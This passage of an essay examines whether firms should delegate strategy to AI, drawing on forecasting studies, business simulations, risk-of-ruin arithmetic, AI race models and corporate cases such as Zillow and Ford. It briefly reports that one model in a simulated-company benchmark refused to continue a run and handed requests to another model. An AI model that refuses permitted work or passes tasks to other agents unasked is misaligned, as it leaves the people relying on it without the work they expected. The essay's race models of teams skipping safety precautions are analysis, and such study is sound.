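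The managers could barely order the projects better than chance, but they found the big winners about as well as the best models did. One explanation is that a single project raised $481,926, more than a third of the total for all 30 projects. A top-five list without that project would lose roughly 40 percentage points in the last column, so this one project could account for the 35-point gap between the managers and the best investor. Gemini's 79% should therefore matter less to a firm that needs to find one great investment than to a firm that has to rank hundreds of small ones.

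The study also bears on whether human approval helps. When Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding a person's judgment to a better machine's makes the result worse. Birch's committee would instead question the system's recommendation and sometimes refuse it, which the study didn't test. No one could have known beforehand, either, that Gemini was the model to trust. A firm that relied on general benchmarks might have chosen one of the Claude models, which finished near the bottom of those tested.

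Predicting the outcome of a Kickstarter campaign is also easier than running a battery firm. The campaign ends within weeks, rivals don't change their plans in response to the forecast, and the forecaster doesn't have to build anything. The format may also have suited the models, since GPT-5 wrote the summaries and a venture investor would normally want to see the product and question its founders. Csaszar and colleagues accept most of these limits, and they recommend AI mainly to screen proposals first when a firm has more than people can read.

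### Other tests against events

Forecasting tournaments apply the same principle to public events such as elections. Forecasters give a probability before anyone knows the outcome, and organisers often score them by the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and lower scores are better. Csaszar and colleagues cite Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), who found that the combined forecasts of several language models rivalled those of human crowds.

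A good tournament record would help Alder with questions like "Will a large carmaker adopt supercapacitors by 2028?" It would help less with choosing the research split, because Alder would never find out what the splits it rejected would have earned.

Share prices give a quicker measure of some company decisions. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a study by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which machine-learning models given a long record of past deals predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision-makers did. That reaction is a forecast by investors, and an acquisition they welcome can still lose money for a decade.

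Results from real firms are closer to what Alder cares about. In a field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI adviser built on GPT-4 and compared them with owners who didn't have one. The adviser made no clear difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those who had been struggling did worse. The owners chose their own questions and decided which answers to follow, so the experiment tested advice rather than delegation, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the uneven effect is a reason not to judge AI advice by its average. If poor advice caused the losses, the struggling owners would have lost money by delegating too, but if they chose badly among good suggestions, delegating might have helped them.

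*Can AI Do Strategy?* also describes a study by Kanis and colleagues (2026) of how a language model changes the way people think about a strategic problem. With the model's help, people considered more factors but thought about each in less depth, and their predictions didn't improve. Alder could take some comfort from this, because if models predict well alone but don't improve people's predictions, a firm may have to let the model decide to get the benefit. But the two findings come from different tasks and models, so combining them is speculative.

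### Can a language model come up with a new theory?

Some strategy scholars think that predictions, however good, miss the most important part of strategy. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI relies on probabilities drawn from past data and mostly imitates that data, whereas people can look ahead and create something new. They think a founder's most valuable asset is a theory of how the world could work, which no data supports yet because nobody has tried it.

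*Can AI Do Strategy?* places this kind of thinking at the highest of four levels. At the first level, a firm predicts what will happen if current trends continue. At the second, it estimates the effect of a familiar action, such as a larger advertising budget. At the third, it uses analogies with other firms or countries to work out what an action that is new to the firm might do. At the fourth, it invents a new account of cause and effect. The paper's example is Sam Walton, who built Walmart around an unusual placement of shops that solved a supply problem. Ranking Kickstarter projects is close to the lowest level.

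McBride bases the same doubt on how language models learn and choose words. *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) argues that both pull a model towards the centre of what people have already written, and that strategic breakthroughs are out of reach for the current design. Developers train a model to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text, so it learns common patterns best. When it writes, it gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks a likely one. Suppose it gives "batteries" a 60% chance, "cars" 25%, "phones" 10%, and all other words 5% between them. A common method keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 90%. Here the model could choose only "batteries", "cars" or "phones".

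McBride moves too quickly from a claim about rare words to a claim about rare ideas. A plan to open big discount shops in small towns uses only common words, and each word could be likely given the ones before it, even if nobody had proposed the plan before. If a model has three plausible choices at each of 100 points in a paragraph, it can write more than 10^47 different paragraphs, nearly all of them new. The model might still fail to pick out the one that describes the next Walmart, but to show that, McBride needs a further argument about how models judge ideas, not just how they choose words.

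Csaszar and colleagues' results count against the stronger versions of this view. The Kickstarter projects didn't exist when developers trained the models, and the best models still judged them better than the investors did. But human founders came up with all 30 projects, so the models only had to evaluate other people's theories. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their study may barely measure the abilities Felin and Holweg have in mind.

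GPT-5 kept backing the old product in the Back Bay Battery simulation, but its failure gives the sceptics little support. Another language model, o3-mini, balanced old and new well enough to beat the average student, so a limit that all language models share can't explain GPT-5's failure. The simulation also doesn't require a new theory. Business schools have taught for decades that established firms tend to neglect disruptive technologies, and the models must have read about it many times, so GPT-5 failed to apply a familiar idea rather than to invent a new one.

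The sceptics also need to show that people are good at inventing strategies. People remember Walton because his theory worked. Most founders with bold new theories are forgotten, and a fair comparison would have to include them. Even if only people can invent strategies, Alder may not need to invent one to split its research between two technologies each year, since its managers already know both.

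### From scored decisions to unscored ones

None of these tests scores the decision Alder has delegated, so Alder has to assume that skill on the tests carries over to it. Suppose its system beats Birch's committee by one standard deviation on some test, and that across decision-makers, scores on that test correlate at r with the quality of decisions nobody can score. If the relationship is roughly linear, the best estimate of the system's lead on the unscored decision is r standard deviations. The system is probably the better strategist if r is 0.8, but if r is 0.1, its expected lead is too small to justify much risk. Nobody can measure r directly, because that would require scoring the unscored decisions.

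Researchers can at least check whether skill on one scored test carries over to another, and so far it doesn't seem to. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the best at predicting Kickstarter results, but both did worse than the average student at running the simulated battery firm. If success at picking ventures doesn't carry over to a simulated research budget, Alder has little reason to expect it to carry over to a real one. But these are only two tests with a few models in common, and more tests could show a stronger connection.

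Birch shouldn't be too reassured by this, because nobody has scored its committee's decisions either. In the Kickstarter study, the investors had relevant experience, yet the weakest did about as well as a coin toss. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether AI would make Alder's decision better than people would.

Both firms could learn more by separating out the parts of the decision that they can score. The research split depends on forecasts of next year's sales, material prices and competitors' launches, all of which can be checked within a year or so. Birch could record its system's forecasts alongside the committee's and stop overruling the system wherever it proves more accurate. That would be a sensible use of the Kickstarter evidence, since both tasks involve predicting outside events that soon become known. The forecasts wouldn't settle how much profit to give up now for a stronger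 position in year eight, a trade-off that GPT-5 and o3-mini handled so differently.

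## When does the risk of ruin outweigh faster growth?

Suppose Alder grows faster than Birch because its AI system usually makes better decisions, but the system occasionally makes a mistake big enough to bankrupt the firm. Whether delegating is worthwhile depends on how much growth Alder gains and how much risk it takes on. Nobody knows either figure for a firm like Alder, but made-up figures can show how much risk a given amount of growth is worth.

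### A worked example

As an illustration, say that Alder grows by 30% a year for as long as it survives, and Birch by 20%. They start at the same size, and Birch never goes bankrupt. If Alder's ruin rate is r, its expected size grows by a factor of 1.3 × (1 − r) a year, against 1.2 for Birch. Alder's expected size is therefore larger than Birch's only if

r < 1 − 1.2/1.3 ≈ 7.7%

The table shows where this leads after ten years. In every row, Alder is about 2.2 times Birch's size if it survives.

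| Alder's ruin rate | Chance of surviving ten years | Alder's expected size (Birch = 1) | Survivors among 20 firms like Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 1.82 | 16 |
| 5% | 60% | 1.33 | 12 |
| 7.7% | 45% | 1.00 | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.78 | 7 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.24 | 2 |

At a ruin rate of 10%, delegating is a bad bet for Alder, because a 35% chance of being 2.2 times Birch's size doesn't make up for a 65% chance of ending up with nothing. But if twenty firms take the same bet and their failures are independent, about seven survive, each more than twice Birch's size. The largest battery makers in year ten would then all be delegators, even though delegating was a bad bet for each of them.

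The 7.7% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If delegating raises Alder's growth only from 20% to 22%, the threshold falls to 1.6%. But firms run by people also go bankrupt. If Birch has a ruin rate of 3%, Alder's threshold rises to about 10.5%, and a delegating firm with a 10% ruin rate comes out slightly ahead. The comparison depends on how much risk delegation adds, so a bankruptcy at a delegating firm is weak evidence against delegating unless we also know how often similar firms fail without it. The example also assumes that Alder keeps its growth lead for the full ten years, but Birch could shorten that lead by copying Alder.

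Expected size also matters more to some people than to others. At a ruin rate of 7%, Alder's expected size after ten years is 8% larger than Birch's, but Alder will probably have gone bankrupt by then. A pension fund with a small stake in each of twenty firms that delegate could reasonably accept those odds. A founder with all her savings in Alder, or an engineer who has spent ten years learning its processes, can't spread the risk in the same way. So diversified shareholders may press a firm to delegate when its managers would be sensible to refuse.

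Alder would also struggle to estimate its own ruin rate. A firm with a ruin rate of 10% a year has a 59% chance of avoiding ruin for five years, so five good years are only weak evidence of a low rate. To rule out a rate above 7.7% with 95% confidence, Alder would need about 38 years without a ruin. Twenty firms could collect that much experience in two years by pooling their records, but only if their risks are independent.

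### When every delegator uses the same model

Twenty firms that buy the same AI system may all make the same fatal mistake in the same year. If they always fail together and the ruin rate is 10% a year, there is a 35% chance that all twenty survive ten years and a 65% chance that none do. The average number of survivors is still seven. Alder's own odds don't change, but the chance that some early delegator ends up ahead of the cautious firms falls to 35%, from near certainty when failures were independent.

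In practice, some of the risk would probably be common to all firms. Say there is a 5% chance each year that a shared mistake bankrupts all twenty firms, and that each surviving firm also has a 5.3% chance of going bankrupt independently. Any single firm still has about a 10% chance of going bankrupt each year. Over ten years, there is a 40% chance that the shared mistake happens and no firms survive. Otherwise, about twelve remain.

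Shared failures are also harder to anticipate. When failures are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty firms fails in the first year, so everyone soon learns that delegating is dangerous. If the firms can only fail together, there is a 59% chance that all twenty are still thriving after five years. Birch's directors would then have only five years of experience with one system to go on, though it would look like a hundred years without a bankruptcy. The pension fund would have the same problem, because its twenty stakes would amount to one large bet.

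If the collapse came, Birch might be able to buy its rivals' factories cheaply and take over their customers. But its main supplier might have failed too.

Buying from different vendors may not help much, since the later models that overspent on the old battery in Allen and McDonald's test came from three different companies. But firms using the same model could still get different results, because they would give it different data and instructions. A more recent simulation showed that even identical starting conditions can lead to very different outcomes.

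### Running a simulated software company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had language models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large customers. It has to infer how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay from sales records, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. The company pays for most things immediately but receives the revenue weeks later, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations. Nobody reviews the model's decisions, so the benchmark tests delegation rather than advice.

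The researchers tested 16 models and ran the simulation three times with each. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |
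| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million, and each of them also went bankrupt at least once. The three models that never went bankrupt lost most of their money even in their best runs. There seems to be a trade-off between growth and survival, though taking risks wasn't enough to produce growth. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and four models went bankrupt every time.

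GPT-5.6 Sol's record resembles the worked example. It earned $11.31 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, the average is about $3.8 million, nearly four times the starting sum. The pension fund might welcome that average, but the founder would more likely have lost everything. Three runs are far too few to estimate a ruin rate. A model that goes bankrupt half the time has a one in eight chance of surviving all three. All the runs also used the same random seed, which fixes the simulation's chance events, so they cover only one version of the simulated world. The difference between Sol's results is more striking because the seed was the same, and it suggests that real firms sharing a model might not all fail together.

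A fixed rule with no AI made $15.76 million, more than any of the models. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and bought more computing capacity when usage rose. Chen and colleagues reported the best of many versions of the rule, whereas each model had to run the company without knowing which settings would turn out well. That gave the rule an advantage, but the result still suggests that the models' constant adjustments were worth less than a simple policy followed consistently. Even the rule earned far less than the maximum possible, which the researchers roughly estimate at $2.2 billion. They didn't compare the models with human players, so we don't know whether a committee like Birch's would have kept the company in business.

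The score also counts only cash on the last day, so a firm can score well after losing all its customers, which Alder wouldn't want. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers even earlier in its best run. Ending with cash and no customers is reasonable in a game that stops on day 500, but it is a bad result for a company that has to keep operating. Claude Fable 5 still had customers in the final week.

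Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation reduces the product to a single quality number, because they found no reliable way to assess new product ideas. It also leaves out legal compliance, security and fundraising. The lack of fundraising matters for bankruptcy, since a real start-up with a good product can often ask its investors for more money when it runs out. The software around the model also made a big difference, so a firm that delegates decisions is relying on that software as well as the model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when run through their own developers' coding tools, perhaps because those tools' instructions are written for software engineering.

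These figures come from the study's July 2026 revision, and those in an earlier version were very different. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, the earlier version covered 14 models. Claude Fable 5 made $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million, and GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million in its best run but went bankrupt in the other two. All three beat the fixed rule, though Fable 5 refused to continue in one run and handed some of its requests to Opus 4.8 in the others. In the revision, GPT-5.5's best run fell to $33,000 and it still went bankrupt twice, while the fixed rule's result stayed the same. Alder shouldn't choose its system from a ranking that can change this much within weeks.

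Cambridge Judge Business School ran its car-industry game with 344 people between February and July 2024, and based it on real prices, sales and disruptions such as COVID-19. The AI did well overall but handled sudden shocks poorly. A firm with that record would pull ahead in normal years but be in danger when a shock came, so its results from a calm period would make delegation look safer than it was. However, one of the researchers had founded the company that designed the game, and the AI models of early 2024 are now far out of date. The researchers concluded that AI should support chief executives rather than replace them.

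### Races that reward cutting corners

In the worked example, Birch can ignore Alder because Birch grows by 20% a year whatever Alder does. If only one firm could win the market, losing to Alder would be as bad for Birch as going bankrupt, so Birch might skip its own checks even when the risk would otherwise be too high.

Two mathematical models of races to develop AI describe this kind of pressure. They apply only by analogy to firms that delegate decisions to AI. In this analogy, safety precautions correspond to Birch's checks, and winning the race corresponds to taking the market.

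*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams and ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind which team succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

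Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth se. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

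If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams that are half as hostile, it drops to zero. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more and skipping precautions gains a team less. If Alder gets only a few weeks' head start by skipping approval, this part of the model predicts that Birch will feel little pressure to do the same.

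More information usually raises the risk of disaster. With two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to make up for it. The chance is also 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. If this carries over to firms, published rankings of AI systems' strategic ability could lead them to delegate more recklessly.

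The model's assumption that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it, fits Alder and Birch badly, because Birch may well benefit if Alder goes bankrupt. If we instead give a team a payoff of 0.5 when a rival causes a disaster, the same reasoning raises the safety level from 0.5 to about 0.67 for two fully hostile teams with μ = 1. Firms therefore have less reason to be reckless when they can profit from a reckless rival's collapse.

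In the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a disaster hurts only the player who caused it, which is closer to an ordinary bankruptcy. A safe player needs W rounds to finish the race. An unsafe player moves s times as fast (s now stands for speed) but has a probability p of losing everything it has earned. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, and players who tie share it. Players also earn smaller amounts each round, but safe players bear a cost for being safe, and unsafe players may be caught and lose a round's earnings. In a population of 100, players race in pairs and tend to copy those who do better.

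When the race is short, the prize matters far more than everything else. If both players are safe, each earns an average of B/(2W) per round. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner but may lose everything, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W). Both do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

The worked example has the same threshold, with s = 1.3/1.2. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour can spread even when it makes everyone worse off. Han and colleagues find that copying favours safety only if

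p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players are 50% faster, they do better as a group only when their risk of disaster is below 33%, but unsafe behaviour spreads at any risk below 78%. With the speeds from the worked example, the two thresholds are 7.7% and 69%. These risks cover a whole race rather than a single year, so they can't be compared directly with Alder's ruin rate.

The two thresholds are so far apart because, in the model, a slightly faster player takes everything. In the worked example, though, Alder's extra growth leaves Birch smaller but still growing and profitable. So the model's warning applies to delegation only in markets where coming second is worth very little. Back Bay Battery isn't obviously such a market, since more than one firm can sell supercapacitors.

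Han and colleagues also include players who start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Birch would be one of these if it dissolved its committee as soon as Alder did. In a short race, adding such players barely changes the result. Adding more competitors makes unsafe behaviour more common, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe player, who then wins. In a long race, though, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, so safe players usually do better, especially if unsafe ones are likely to be caught.

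When the risk is low enough, unsafe players do better as a group, and forcing them to slow down makes everyone poorer, so the paper doesn't conclude that regulators should always insist on safety. For AI strategists, the equivalent of forcing players to slow down would be a rule that requires human approval of every decision even though the system hardly ever makes a serious mistake.

Real managers might copy reckless rivals even more readily than the players in this model do. The players compare average results, which include the losses of players hit by disaster, while managers mostly hear about firms that are still in business.

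### Which firms do markets keep?

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximising their expected profits, because those that don't will lose money and disappear. If delegating is the most profitable way to run a firm, his argument suggests that competition will spread delegation whether or not managers believe in it, until only firms that delegate are left.

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly from year to year. Its owner decides how much risk to take and how much cash to pay out to investors, and the firm goes bankrupt if its capital falls to zero. Profit means the total payments investors can expect, with later payments counting for less.

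An owner who wants to maximise profit won't let capital pile up indefinitely, because each extra dollar kept in the firm earns less than the one before and is eventually worth more to investors as a dividend. The best policy is therefore to pay out everything above a certain level. The firm's reserve then never grows beyond that level, however successful the firm is. Sooner or later a long enough run of losses will use it up, so a firm that maximises profit is practically certain to go bankrupt.

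An owner who always pays out less than the firm earns on average does better on survival. Her reserve tends to grow, and a larger reserve can absorb more bad years. Suppose the reserve grows by m a year on average, with a yearly standard deviation of σ. By a standard formula for random processes of this kind, the chance that a reserve of y will ever run out is

exp(−2my/σ²)

For example, if the reserve grows by $2 million a year with a standard deviation of $10 million, a firm that starts with $50 million has a 14% chance of ever going bankrupt. The chance falls to 2% if the firm starts with $100 million, but it is 100% for the profit maximiser.

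Cautious owners still need investors, and Dutta and Radner show that they can find them if their firms are productive enough to pay the market rate of return and have money left over. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms therefore belong to owners who weren't maximising profit. Friedman's argument holds in this model only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and in unlimited numbers. If copying takes any time, some of the cautious firms get funding and outlive the rest.

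This is only partly encouraging for Birch. "In the end" could mean several centuries, and until then the profit maximisers pay their investors more. Firms in the model also don't take customers from each other, so a firm can survive forever without leading its market. And delegating isn't the same as maximising profit, since Birch's committee could pay out too much in dividends and Alder could tell its system to keep plenty of cash.

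*Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), however, finds that market selection does favour firms that maximise profit. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that this needn't be true when firms are large enough to affect each other. A firm may then do well by giving up some of its own profit to hurt its rivals more, for example by starting a price war it can survive longer than they can. So an AI system that pursued profit alone could lose to one willing to be spiteful, and we couldn't infer from either result which system had better judgment.

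For Alder, the most useful idea in this literature is the reserve. Alder can't check whether its system has chosen the right research split, but it can easily check how much cash it has. Suppose it lets the system choose the split but sets a firm minimum cash balance. If the minimum cuts Alder's growth from 30% to 27% and its ruin rate from 10% to 4%, its expected size grows by a factor of 1.27 × 0.96 ≈ 1.22 a year, compared with 1.17 without the minimum and 1.2 for Birch. Alder's expected growth would then be slightly higher than Birch's instead of lower, and setting the minimum requires no judgment about supercapacitors. Alder would also have to limit long-term contracts, because a system that can sign a ten-year supply agreement can bankrupt the firm while the bank balance still looks healthy.

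## What happened to organisations that automated judgment early?

No well-known company has gone as far as Alder. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the same *Strategy Science* special issue as *Can AI Do Strategy?*, reports that no AI system is in use as an "end-to-end" strategist. Companies instead use AI for separate steps. Language models are starting to help draft options, such as a new pricing scheme. Older forecasting systems estimate demand or risk, and optimisation software picks from the options people have allowed.

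One survey of British business leaders suggests far more delegation. According to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 62% of them use AI to make most of their decisions, and 46% rely on it more than on their colleagues' advice. Confluent, the company behind the survey, had a commercial interest in the answers because it sells software for streaming data in real time. In the same survey, 91% of leaders said they would feel more confident using AI that had real-time data, and 67% planned to invest in more data streaming.

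"Using AI to make a decision" could mean asking a chatbot for pros and cons or letting software choose whom to hire. But 70% of the leaders also said they second-guess their own judgment when AI disagrees with it. A manager who usually defers to the AI when they disagree has given it what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even if she still signs off on every decision.

In the best-documented cases, firms automated narrower judgments than Alder's: what a house is worth, whether a car part is faulty, how to answer a customer. People still made the strategic decisions, but the cases can show how firms come to remove checks, how long errors take to appear and what they cost.

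### Zillow buys houses

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, began buying homes to repair and resell in 2018, a business called iBuying. Its profit depended on predicting what a house would sell for three to six months later, as WRAL TechWire explains. Zillow had money tied up in each house until it sold, and learned only then how accurate the prediction had been.

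At first, a team of property experts in Seattle vetted Zillow's offers, but according to BloombergQuint, the company reduced their role so that it could make offers faster and more cheaply. In February 2021, it used the Zestimate, its website's automatic valuation, as an initial offer in some markets, with no pricing expert involved.

According to Fortune (2022), Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, helped the company to a record $52 million profit in the first quarter of 2021, after which Zillow sped up its buying. But Zillow's accounts show that the segment that contained Zillow Offers lost about $118 million before tax in the first half of that year, while the website's advertising business made a large profit. House prices were also rising quickly, which can make even a badly priced purchase look like a good decision.

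By spring, Zillow's forecasts were too low, so its offers were weak and it was buying fewer homes than it wanted while its rival Opendoor stayed ahead. Managers responded with a plan to catch up, which they called Project Ketchup. Views by the Bay (2021), a blog, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zillow began offering well above the values its algorithm and analysts had estimated. It bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021).

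On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had already reduced the book value of its homes by $304 million because it no longer expected to sell them for what it had paid. The loss was equivalent to about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes it bought that quarter.

Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators for 2021, separates home buying from everything else:

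| Profit or loss before tax | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | −$320 million | −$881 million |
| Website and advertising | $263 million | $545 million |
| Mortgages | $5 million | −$52 million |
| Corporate costs | −$117 million | −$138 million |
| Whole company | −$170 million | −$527 million |

Without the homes segment, Zillow would have made about $355 million in 2021. That figure only roughly indicates how a similar firm would have done if it had stayed out of iBuying, because home buying also brought some customers to Zillow's mortgage business.

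Zillow had little room for error. Its gross margin on homes, the share of revenue left after paying for the houses and repairs, was 5% in 2020. The Zestimate's median error for homes not on the market was 7.26%, though Zillow Offers used other information too. Errors in both directions would not cancel out over thousands of purchases, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose Zillow makes 100 offers, half of them 7% too high and half 7% too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, Zillow buys 30 overpriced homes and 10 underpriced ones. It overpays by 3.5% on average, which would use up most of the margin even though the model has no bias.

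### Did the algorithm or the managers fail?

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the closure of Zillow Offers on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. In a letter to shareholders, quoted in Mortgage News Daily's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down*, Zillow admitted that its forecasts had missed in both directions by much more than it had thought possible. The pandemic had briefly frozen the housing market and then set off a boom, and the model's training data contained few similar swings.

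Investors who sued Zillow allege instead that Project Ketchup added "overlays" to prices that the algorithm and analysts had set, as summarised in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Midpage, a legal research service, puts the alleged overlays at 4% to 8% of the price, enough to wipe out most or all of a 5% margin. These are still allegations, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

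If the investors are right, managers overrode the model's lower prices, and the case counts against overriding AI as much as against trusting it. But those managers had just seen the model miss a boom. They had to guess whether it was still wrong, and a wrong guess would mean either buying too few homes or losing money. They also had fewer people to ask, because they had cut back on the experts who used to vet each offer.

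Either way, people made the strategic decisions. Zillow's executives chose to enter iBuying and set a target of 5,000 purchases a month. The algorithm helped decide what to pay for each house, an operational decision repeated thousands of times. Zillow's case should have been easier than Alder's, because each sale tested a forecast. But Zillow bought thousands of homes before it had enough sale results to judge the forecasts.

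Competition seems to have affected Zillow in the way the racing models in the previous section describe. Zillow took more risk because a rival was ahead, but it didn't catch up. Opendoor continued after Zillow left, but reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for 2022, when the housing market turned. The Real Deal (2021) blames Zillow's execution, pointing out that competitors had long used similar software to buy and sell homes at a profit. Opendoor's later loss makes that explanation look incomplete.

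Zillow's final forecast for its houses was also wrong, but this time it was too pessimistic. In February 2022, Barton said the remaining homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected, according to RISMedia (2022).

The company was never close to ruin. Zillow reported ending 2021 with $3.1 billion in cash and investments, even after spending $302 million on its own shares in December. Its shareholders did much worse, as its market value fell from $48.35 billion in February 2021 to $16 billion in November, according to *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022). That is far more than Zillow lost on the houses, perhaps because investors had also been paying for the growth they expected from iBuying.

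### Ford brings back its engineers

Ford automated part of the job of spotting faults before cars reached customers, which used to depend on experienced engineers. Anderson's *Ford Just Learned AI Isn't Better* quotes Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, as saying the company was "relying more and more on automated quality systems". These included 900 AI cameras, and according to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*, they missed defects that experienced staff caught.

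Ford executives traced part of the problem to missing data. TechSpot reports that departing engineers took with them knowledge they had built up over many product cycles and often never written down. That knowledge therefore never reached the AI's training data. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Ford had hired about 350 experienced engineers over three years, many of whom had worked there before.

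The cost of the mistake is hard to estimate. Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, according to Motor1, but recalls often involve cars built years earlier, and by then Ford had been hiring engineers for about two years. In June 2026 Ford came top among mainstream brands in a J.D. Power quality survey for the first time in 16 years, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). Its chief executive, Jim Farley, says the company is saving hundreds of millions of dollars on warranties and recalls. The engineers may deserve much of the credit, but other changes at Ford over those three years could also have contributed.

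Ford still uses AI, and the veteran engineers it rehired now retrain the quality systems and teach younger staff. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), from a monitor of AI incidents, treats one report of the case as describing a successful quality strategy that includes AI, and finds no sign in that report that the AI caused harm.

Inspecting parts is an operational task, but Ford's problem could also arise with strategic decisions. If Alder's managers stop making research decisions, the best of them may leave, and the rest will get less practice at making them. After five years Alder might want its old committee back and find that nobody can run it. Ford could hire from a large pool of former employees and supplier specialists. A small battery maker might have no such pool, so its decision to delegate would be harder to reverse than it first seemed.

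### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported early success with its AI assistant, according to Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about companies that regretted AI layoffs. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees and expected to gain $40 million in profit in 2024.

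A little over a year later, Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had pushed cost cutting in customer service too far. Klarna began a trial of remote human agents who log in when there is demand, so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal was only partial, because Klarna kept its assistant and the new jobs resembled app-based driving work more than the old customer service jobs. The first month's figures had measured how many conversations the assistant handled, which is easy to count. How customers felt about those conversations mattered more in the long run but took longer to learn.

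Commonwealth Bank of Australia discovered its mistake sooner. In July 2025 it cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Work AI Handed Back* that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The finance workers' union took the case to a tribunal, and about a month after announcing the cuts, the bank withdrew them and admitted that its assessment had been flawed.

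A bank can count its phone calls every day, so this decision was about as easy to check as a business decision can be. The bank still misread the evidence until a union challenged it. That is a reason to doubt that Alder would promptly notice a six-year research programme going wrong.

### Meta stops halfway

Meta planned a much bigger change. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes Project OT, which executives drew up in January 2026. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise the agents. In the most drastic scenarios, some teams would shrink by up to 60%.

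Meta also removed some of its ordinary checks. An early pilot replaced fixed six-month planning cycles with four-week sprints, and in a guide for other teams, its organisers recommended fewer layers of middle management. By June, at least 11 units had adopted small "pods", whose leaders had no formal management authority. According to one internal post, unit heads would decide ratings and promotions with the help of "AI systems", although Meta told Reuters that people make those decisions.

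On 20 May, Meta laid off 10% of its employees. The night before, it had called off planning for a second round in November. Internal figures in Huxiu's article point to one possible reason for calling it off. Compared with a year earlier, employees using AI made 220% more changes to Meta's code, but the number of new features and upgrades released to users grew by only 36%. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and employees spent 70% more time dealing with them.

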